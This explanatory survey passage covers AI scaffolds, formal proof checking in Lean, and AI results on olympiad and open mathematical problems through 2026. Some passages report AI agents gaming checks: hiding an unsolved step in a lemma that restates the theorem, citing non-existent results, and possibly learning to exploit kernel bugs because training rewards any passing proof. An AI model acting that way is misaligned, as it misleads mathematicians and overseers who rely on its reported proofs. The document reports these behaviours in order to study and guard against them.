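*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) separates the human contribution from AlphaEvolve's unusually clearly. The paper lowered the best upper bound on ω, the exponent that describes how quickly the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size, from 2.371339 to 2.371177. A new optimisation method that the researchers designed accounted for about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve's refinements to that method produced the other 40%.

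The evolutionary machinery may not have been necessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared such systems with two much simpler methods. One asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. Both were competitive with the full systems.

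*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The test compared 30 scaffolds on three mathematical problems with four open models, giving every scaffold the same number of samples for each model and problem. The baseline repeatedly asked the model to improve the best program so far. Occasionally going back to a weaker program helped in some cases and hurt in others. No scaffold was reliably best, and versions of OpenEvolve, an open-source system based on AlphaEvolve, generally did worse than simpler alternatives. It worked better to start several scaffolds, stop the ones that were doing badly and give their remaining budget to the others. The largest model had 120 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to leading models.

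With stronger models, it may be better to let the model run the search. In AgentDiscover, the model chooses which earlier programs to look up in the database, runs its own experiments and decides what to try next. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared it with four other systems on an Anthropic programming task where the goal is to write the fastest possible code for a simulated processor. All five used Claude Opus 5. AgentDiscover's code took 1,016 cycles after $25 of model use, while the best result from the other systems was 1,098 cycles after $118. On 11 other tasks, where every system used Claude Opus 4.6, AgentDiscover came first on seven and tied for first on four. Most of these scores come from single runs, but it also had the best average on all nine tasks that the team repeated.

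Here a newer model made part of a scaffold unnecessary. The same happened with chain-of-thought prompting, since models trained by reinforcement learning now write out their steps unprompted.

Software engineering provides the most data. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs for agents to fix, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects these scores:

| Scaffold | Model | Bugs fixed |
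|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent with tools | Claude Opus 4 | 73.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% |
| OpenHands, a full framework | Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.6% |
| Anthropic's own set-up | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |

The minimal scaffold gives the model only a command line. Switching to a newer model added 24 points in both the minimal scaffold and the full framework. With Opus 4.5, moving from the minimal scaffold to the full framework added less than one point, and Anthropic's own set-up added about three more.

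Scaffolds make a bigger difference on some other tests. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). But when *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks, the main difference was in the number of tokens used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three.

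Starace found the largest effect in a fairly recent model. The comparison used GAIA, a test of general office-style tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between the best and worst scaffolds, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from structured designs on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The basic agent had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the difference. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes, so a separate planning stage may have supplied reasoning that the models would otherwise have done themselves.

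Small tests can exaggerate these effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on a customer-service test. The test had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks, and chance alone could account for about two of them.

The scaffold can also change which model ranks highest. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree when they rank the same models on the same tasks. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second figure is very uncertain. A score on a test like OnlineMind2Web therefore measures a particular model and scaffold together, and is weak evidence about the model alone.

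These comparisons suggest that scaffolds help most when they supply something a model lacks, such as a checker, a suitable tool or a way to keep track of a long task. Scaffolding beyond that often adds little. Most of the progress in bug fixing since 2024 has come from better models.

### Whether Claude Code is neurosymbolic

Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, instead argues that the coding agent Claude Code is "better because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. Marcus points to print.ts, a file at the centre of Claude Code's leaked source code. One function in it runs to 3,167 lines, with 486 branch points and conditions nested 12 levels deep. Marcus describes it as classical symbolic AI of a kind that John McCarthy and Herbert Simon would have recognised. The essay also counts AlphaEvolve and code interpreters as neurosymbolic.

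Critics reply that nearly all software contains if–then rules, so by this standard any chatbot with a program to check users' passwords would be neurosymbolic. In their view, Claude Code's rules pass information to and from the model, and the model works out how to solve the problem. They also see a function with 486 branch points as a sign of untidy programming rather than a new approach to AI. Marcus agrees that the symbolic code is a mess but still thinks combining it with a model is an important step.

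The usual definitions don't settle this. Belle and Marcus include any framework that uses reasoning mechanisms to "combine, enhance or otherwise support" neural networks, which, as the first section mentioned, leaves open whether a Python interpreter counts. An interpreter might not count in the same way as a SAT solver. A SAT solver has the search built in, so it can determine that the five clauses from the section on symbolic systems are unsatisfiable once it receives them. A Python interpreter can reach the same result only if someone, perhaps the model, writes a program that does the search. Control code like Claude Code's could pass the clauses to the model and return its answer without doing any logic on them. An agent can also use an interpreter to run a SAT solver, so the boundaries can shift within a single task.

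People can go on disagreeing about the word, but Marcus's claim about why Claude Code is better is testable. An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and measures how much worse it gets. The most useful one here would keep the model, tools, instructions and budget the same, and replace the rule-based control code with the shortest loop that still works. A large drop in performance would support Marcus, while a small one would support the critics. Two further versions would help to interpret the result:

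| Change to the system | What a large drop would suggest |
|---|---|
| Replace the control code with a minimal loop | The hand-written rules do important work |
| Keep the control code, but stop the agent from running programs and tests | Exact execution and checking do important work |
| Keep the control code and tools, but use an older model | The network does important work |

Existing results cover only part of this. The scores on SWE-bench Verified show a large drop with older models and a very small one with a minimal scaffold, which favours the critics. Claude Code's lead of almost ten points on SWE-bench Pro is more favourable to Marcus, but Claude Code differs from the standard scaffold in its tools and instructions as well as its rules. In both comparisons the model could run programs throughout, so they don't measure how much worse a coding agent would perform without an interpreter.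 A large drop in performance would support Marcus's broader case for combining neural networks with symbolic tools, even if print.ts contributed almost nothing.

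## Joining models to formal proof checkers

A model joined to a formal proof checker gets precise feedback while it works, and a user can rely on the finished proof without trusting the model that wrote it.

### A theorem in Lean

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The following very small Lean proof, based on an example in *From Sorry to QED* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), shows that if two natural numbers are equal, the first is less than or equal to the second.

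```
theorem eq_implies_le (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : a ≤ b := by
  apply Nat.le_of_eq
  exact h
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, which is that two natural numbers a and b satisfy a ≤ b if a = b. The assumption that a = b is named h. The two lines after `by` are tactics, commands that change what remains to prove. The first uses a library theorem that equal numbers satisfy ≤, so the goal changes from a ≤ b to a = b. The second supplies the assumption h, and no goals remain.

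Lean turns the tactics into a complete proof, in this case `Nat.le_of_eq h`, and passes it to the kernel, the small program that checks whether it proves the statement. This means nobody needs to trust the tactics, or the person or model that chose them. As overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* points out, a theorem looks like a function whose return type is the statement. The kernel checks that the proof has that type, much as a compiler checks that a function returns a value of its declared type.

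In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then accepts the goal provisionally and checks the rest of the file. This lets a person or a model test the outline of an argument before filling in the details, but the theorem remains unproved until every `sorry` it depends on has been replaced with a proof.

### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which appeared in *Nature* in January 2024, used its own formal language for geometry instead of Lean. It divided the work between a deduction engine and a small language model:

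1. The engine applies geometric rules and algebra to the diagram until it can derive nothing new.
2. If the conclusion is not among the results, the language model proposes a construction, such as a new point.
3. The engine starts again with the larger diagram.
4. The loop repeats until the engine reaches the conclusion or time runs out.

Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A standard proof adds the midpoint D of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal. The engine can deduce this once D is added. Choosing D is harder, because there are infinitely many possible points and most are useless.

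The language model learned to choose constructions by training on about 100 million synthetic examples, which required no human proofs. To create the examples, Google DeepMind generated random diagrams, had the engine derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to the points that its proof used. Any of those points that did not appear in the statement of the fact was an example of a useful construction.

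AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, while the best earlier program solved 10. The deduction engine alone solved 14, so the model's constructions accounted for 11 more. But the test included only problems that the system's language could express, which excluded geometric inequalities, for example.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, worked in Lean and could therefore attempt many more kinds of problem. It used reinforcement learning, which required many problems in formal notation, but few existed. The first step was therefore autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. A language model turned about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. Some were mistranslations, but these could still be useful for practice because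 Lean can check a proof of any statement.

AlphaProof then learned from these statements by trying to prove or disprove them. At each point in a proof, a neural network generated possible tactics and estimated how much work remained. A tree search explored these tactics, and Lean applied each one and returned the new goals. Training the network on successful proofs and disproofs improved later searches.

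For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the test. It generated many variations on each problem, including special cases and generalisations, and learned from those it could solve before returning to the original. This can help when the original is so hard that the model has no successful attempts to learn from, as described in the section on reward training.

For the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Four full solutions at seven points each gave 28 out of 42. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) records this as a silver-medal performance,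 and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* notes that it was one point short of gold. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

### Open problems in number theory and combinatorics

By 2026, general-purpose models could write Lean well enough to attempt research problems. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested four agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each started from a Lean file that stated a theorem and had `sorry` for its proof. The model edited the file, Lean reported any errors, and the model tried again. If a `sorry` was still there at the end of a session, the model wrote down what it had learned for the next one. The agents differed in what they added to this loop:

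| Agent | Can call AlphaProof on part of a proof | Shares attempts in a common pool |
|---|---|---|
| A, the basic agent | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D, the full agent | Yes | Yes |

The common pool uses evolutionary search, as AlphaEvolve does. This is awkward for proofs because an unfinished proof has no natural score. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had a cheaper model compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, then converted its judgements into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

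The full agent attempted 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, or variants of them. It solved nine, including two parts of a question from 1970, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Experts confirmed that each Lean statement matched the original conjecture.

Problem 125, open since 1996, is one of the problems the agents solved. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, which begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9. Let B be the same for base 4, which begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16. The question was whether the sums of one number from each set always make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, once N is large. There are more than enough pairs to produce every number, so counting them doesn't settle the question. However, the sums have gaps wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest number in A below 243 is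 121, and the largest in B below 256 is 85, so no sum falls between 207 and 242. The agent's proof used gaps of this kind repeatedly to show that the share can fall as close to zero as we like.

In one attempt at this problem, the model outlined a proof and AlphaProof completed every part except one. The model treated this part as too large and split off two smaller claims, one about finding close powers and one about the gaps near them. AlphaProof then proved everything that was left.

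The full agent also attempted 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had translated into Lean. To catch mistranslations, the agent first had to prove that the Lean definition gave the correct opening terms of the sequence. This tested the definition but not the conjecture, so people also reviewed the results. They found that 44 of the proofs were of correctly translated conjectures that nobody had proved before.

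#### Failures and mistranslations

The agent failed on more than 97% of the Erdős problems. In a sample of these failures, it often moved the whole difficulty into one supporting lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words and ended in `sorry`. Telling it not to do this did not help. It also relied on supposedly known results that did not exist. A prose proof with either fault might have looked complete, but in Lean the unproved part remained visible.

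In several early successes, the agent solved a different problem from the one intended. The original wording of problem 125 referred only to "density", which has several definitions. The agent first found a proof for one definition, the maintainers of the problem list clarified that they meant another, and the agent then solved that version too. It also settled a question from Ben Green's list of open problems for real-valued functions, but Green had meant complex-valued ones. The team found a likely counterexample to the intended version numerically, and the agent proved that it worked. Lean had accepted the proofs of the unintended versions because they were correct proofs of the statements it was given.

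#### The basic agent

Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran the simpler agents on the nine Erdős problems that the full agent had solved. The basic agent also solved all nine, given 100 independent attempts at each. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two hard problems, 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the others. Neither AlphaProof on its own nor basic agents with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

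Most of the ability therefore came from a strong general model and feedback from Lean. The comparison may even favour the full agent, because it excluded any problems that the full agent missed but the basic agent might have solved. When the team chose the full agent for the main experiment, simpler loops had not done well on competition problems. The team attributes the improvement since then to both better models and Lean's feedback, and expects that the full agent's advantage on hard problems may shrink as models improve.

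The cost per solved problem leaves out the hundreds of failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a more complete figure for a harder set, 68 open Erdős problems chosen in advance for their mathematical interest. With a budget of $300 per problem, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Including failures, GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost roughly $10,000 each. Competition problems are now far cheaper to solve. *Eureka* (2026), an open-source service, spends an average of $0.17 in token charges per problem, including failed attempts, on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems in Lean.

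### Repairing a nearly complete proof

A model's proof can have a sound outline and still fail in Lean because it omits a routine condition. MathEye, the system that Chen and colleagues presented in November 2026, keeps the outline and looks for the smallest set of gaps that a person needs to settle:

1. A model writes a proof in Lean.
2. MathEye replaces each part that fails with `sorry`, so Lean can check the rest.
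3. It draws a graph of how the remaining claims depend on one another.
4. A relative of the SAT solver, called a MaxSAT solver, picks the cheapest set of claims that would settle all the others.
5. MathEye puts those claims to a mathematician in ordinary notation, and uses the answers to complete the proof.

One test problem concerns an odd function f, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x), with a continuous derivative. The model's proof had two early gaps because it did not show that f(0) = 0 or that the integral of the derivative from 0 to x is f(x) − f(0). Separate questions about these gaps would have had an estimated total cost of 3. MathEye instead used a single question, with a cost of 2, about whether f(x) equals the integral of its derivative from 0 to x. A "yes" made the other two questions unnecessary.

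With a mathematician's help, MathEye solved 28 of 30 problems in analysis and algebra, whereas five fully automatic systems solved nine between them. The comparison is uneven because MathEye could ask the mathematician about steps that the model had failed to prove. Its symbolic analysis of dependencies reduced the number of questions by 55% by finding which steps matter, but it doesn't prove those steps. MathEye can also treat a mathematician's "yes" as an assumption in the final proof, in which case Lean guarantees the conclusion only if that assumption is true.

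### What a passed check establishes

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposes four questions to ask about a Lean proof. They are whether the Lean statement matches the statement in ordinary language, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes the last two.

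#### The statement

Buzzard gives a short attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In his version, if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is false, despite looking right, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because a statement only has to be well formed to compile, not true.

People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone added the condition n < 3 to the condition above, no value of n would satisfy both, and the theorem would be trivially true. A model could prove it in a line or two, and Lean would accept the proof.

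Fermat's statement is short enough for an expert to check at a glance, but other statements depend on long chains of definitions. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of new code to state the conjecture. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a mistake in the list of groups would probably make the classification false.

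In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result. Buzzard had no reason to expect the other files to fail his tests, but nobody had yet run the tests systematically.

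A system can avoid many of these problems if people supply the statements and it only has to formalise the proofs. Naskrecki's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* separates translating a statement, where the difficulty is preserving its meaning, from translating a proof, which Lean can check. *LeanMarathon* (2026) gave its agents the text of two research papers and a separate file of the seven theorems to prove. The agents formalised all seven in about 27,000 lines of Lean. A reader still has to check the seven statements and the definitions they use, but not the proofs.

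#### The code

Compiling a formal proof can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling it. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it compiled.

Code can also compile without proving the theorem. It might contain `sorry`, assume the result as a new axiom, or change the meaning of a symbol in the statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends different checks for honest and "malicious" proofs, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For a person's own work, the check marks in the editor are usually enough. For an AI-generated proof, the manual recommends Comparator, a tool that takes the statement from a separate trusted file and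 verifies that the submitted code proves it using only permitted axioms.

### The 2026 kernel bug and verified checkers

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture states that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and otherwise multiply it by three and add one, you always eventually reach 1. The code contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it, but the proof was false. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026).

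The bug concerned data types defined partly in terms of themselves, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts these into simpler types before checking them, but the conversion sometimes dropped part of the definition, so the kernel never checked that part. Code could hide an invalid expression in that part and use it to prove "False", from which every statement follows. Ordinary Lean code could not do this, because an earlier stage caught the error, but a program could bypass that stage by sending the definition directly to the kernel. Lean's developers published a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example of the bug.

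An independent checker called nanoda should have caught the false proof, because it checked the place that the kernel had missed. But a week-old version of nanoda had a different bug, and the proof exploited both. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work if users keep them up to date, since fooling two of them took two separate bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, is less impressed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares independent checkers to a spare car that breaks down at the same time as the first, and says he knows of no case in which such a checker caught a false proof that had got past a kernel.

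Evidence supports both positions. After the Collatz incident, an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. However, the Lean Language Reference describes another bug whose false proof nanoda also accepted. *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel, and that the bugs in Lean 4's kernel arrived with features added for speed.

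The developers responded by proving a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a new kernel that Claude wrote in Lean under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. Claude also wrote a proof that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. "False" cannot have a model, so con-leche should never accept a proof of it. The verified checker is still fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

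Users still have to trust that the set theory used in the proof about con-leche is consistent. This is a fairly standard assumption, and *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier results showing that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory with certain very large infinite sets is. Users also have to trust the official kernel, which checked the proof, because a kernel bug could in principle have hidden a mistake in it. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have bugs. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. Both versions would accept the same false proof only if the same compiler error affected both.

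Lean now includes both, and a single command runs them alongside the official kernel and two other checkers. In November, people who wanted to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis turned to con-leche, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But training rewards any proof that passes, so a model might learn to exploit bugs if that were easier than finding a real proof.

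### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a different objection in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, that the proof in the accompanying paper may be wrong even if the Lean proof is valid and the statement is right.

They show this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is clearly not negative for x ≥ −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write their argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who knew only that the proof had passed might have thought the original argument was right.

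The usual method of translation makes this likely, because the model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it and is not rewarded for staying close to the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the model has to depart from it to get its code accepted.

Bastounis and colleagues accept the reply that the theorem stated in Lean is still proved. They also do not claim that their main example, OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, is wrong. A faulty proof in a paper does not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, as long as the Lean proof is sound and the statement is right.

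Differences between the paper and the Lean code matter more to someone who wants to use other parts of the paper. One lemma in the OpenAI paper bounds the derivatives of a solution using four more derivatives of the input, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. The weaker, five-derivative version is enough for the final theorem, but a mathematician who relied on the four-derivative version in later work would be using a claim that Lean had not checked.

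Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but translation may still succeed in most cases. Similarly, Vampire proves thousands of theorems even though first-order logic is undecidable.

Even a faithful translation does not make a reader understand the argument. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Unlike with most authorities, anyone with a large enough computer can repeat Lean's check. But Friedman's point holds for anyone who wants to know why a theorem is true, which a proof of 13 million lines does little to explain.

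## Which systems solved olympiad and open mathematical problems

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but its check doesn't show who found the proof, how many attempts failed first or what it cost. The mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 vary widely in these respects. Some came from one prompt to one model, while others took months of work with an expert or thousands of agents running at once.

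### The 2025 and 2026 olympiads

Google DeepMind's 2024 entries to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) needed the problems translated into formal language and took up to three days. The next year, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit, as Luong and Lockhart report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). It solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), an experimental OpenAI model also wrote full-credit solutions to five problems in ordinary language, without using Lean or any other tool.

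Google described its method only in general terms. Deep Think explores several possible solutions in parallel and can combine them before it answers. Google also trained the model with new reinforcement learning techniques, gave it a collection of good solutions, and added general tips on olympiad problems to its instructions. IMO coordinators marked Gemini's solutions by the same criteria as students' work, but Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the organisation could not validate the methods, the amount of computing power or whether people had helped, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

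Other teams still worked in Lean. At the start-up Harmonic, people translated the 2025 problem statements into Lean by hand. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, then drafted a proof in ordinary language, split it into lemmas, translated the lemmas into Lean and searched for a formal proof of each. A separate symbolic program for geometry derived relations between angles and lengths using Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve systems of linear equations. Aristotle also solved five of the six problems. By 2025, working in Lean no longer gave a higher score, but Lean could check the proofs without anyone having to read them.

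The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) took place in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, with a gold-medal boundary of 29 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, as AFP reports in *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 students achieved a perfect score. The companies received the problems after the students took the exam. Xiaohongshu says that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions and that nobody intervened while its model worked.

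Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) gives prices for models that anyone can use. Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran eight models on the 2026 problems. These are some of the results:

| Model | Score out of 42 | Price of one run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
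| Median student | 16 | |

The scores are somewhat inflated because Cline took each model's best score on each problem from several attempts, while the price covers only one run. Other models graded the proofs. When Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four systems, Kimi K3 scored 42, compared with 35 in Cline's test, so small differences between the models mean little. Even at ten times Cline's figure, a gold-medal score would cost little more than a dollar.

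Teams that use Lean now also check whether the formal proof covers the whole solution. In *Magenta* (2026), a final judge compares the original problem and informal solution with the Lean statement and proof, and rejects the solution if the formal proof omits part of the informal argument. This partly answers Bastounis and colleagues' objection that a valid Lean proof can hide a faulty written one, although the judge can make mistakes that Lean would not.

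Axiom Math's AxiomProver, a multi-agent system that writes proofs in Lean, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system solved eight by the end of the contest and the other four over the following days. The first problem took 110 minutes and seven million tokens, and its proof was 652 lines long.

Contest problems have known solutions that a student can find in a few hours, so a high score is weak evidence of research ability. Kevin Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he could not have helped any of the research mathematicians there.

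### The open problems of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that specialists had already solved. At least two had been open for years before they were solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says such proofs are hard to check without expert review. Within a few months, models were proving results that no specialist had proved.

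*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), which djbinder posted on LessWrong in December, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. It counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The ranking measures fame rather than difficulty, and one argument can settle several related problems at once. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, which is evidence against the idea that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples.

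The main results of 2026 came about in quite different ways:

| Result | Source of the argument | Check | What people did | Reported effort or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős unit distance, May | General-purpose OpenAI model | Outside mathematicians | Chose the problems, explained the proof | – |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | Levent Alpöge with Claude Fable 5 | Lean | Worked with the model | – |
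| Ten open problems, August | Internal OpenAI model | Lean | Chose the problems, helped write the papers | About $2,000 of tokens |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | Unreleased Claude model | Two mathematicians and Lean | Kept the model going, reviewed its work | 31 million output tokens |
| Navier–Stokes with an external force, September | About 10,000 OpenAI agents | Lean | Devised the underlying strategy, steered the agents | 130 billion output tokens |
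| 372 groups of results, October | Internal OpenAI model | Lean for some | Chose about 4,000 problems | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Local smoothing, October | OpenAI models | Lean | – | – |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge with Claude | Lean and several independent checkers | Set the direction | About six weeks from the first step in Alpöge's timeline |
| VP ≠ VNP, November | Anthropic and OpenAI models | Lean | – | – |

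### Proofs from a single model

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points in a plane. Four points, for example, can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and describes it as a new general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor scaffolded to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it, so neither the discovery nor the check depended on a symbolic program.

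In August OpenAI published ten more results, this time with Lean proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI's document is 249 pages long, and the main question behind each result had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost at about $2,000 in total, though Willison (2026) reads this as the cost per problem. Either figure is far less than a mathematician's salary for the same work. But OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems the model had failed to solve, so the cost of the whole effort is unknown.

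Henry Yuen, who specializes in the subject of one of these papers, found the paper hard to learn from. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that it explains routine material at length and then introduces the crucial step in Section 4 as if it were obvious. The Lean proof did not help Yuen understand the argument.

One of the ten results was that there exist nonsofic groups, which are infinite groups that cannot be approximated by permutations of finite sets. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that after OpenAI's announcement, two models already available to the public, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, also proved this in their ordinary chat interfaces. So at least this result did not require a stronger model or elaborate scaffolding. But anyone who tried the problem after the announcement had a valuable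 advantage, because they knew that this one, out of thousands of open problems, was within reach, and they knew which answer to aim for.

OpenAI tried this approach on a much larger scale in October, when it released 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems. Most of the results came from a single agent given one prompt, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it succeeded on roughly one in eleven. If the failed attempts used as much computing power as the successful ones, the total was equivalent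 to about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result.

OpenAI warned that results in the release without formal proofs might contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. Lean would reject a step that relied on the wrong sign. Nobody yet knows how many similar errors remain in the papers that Lean has not checked.

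### Computation during the search

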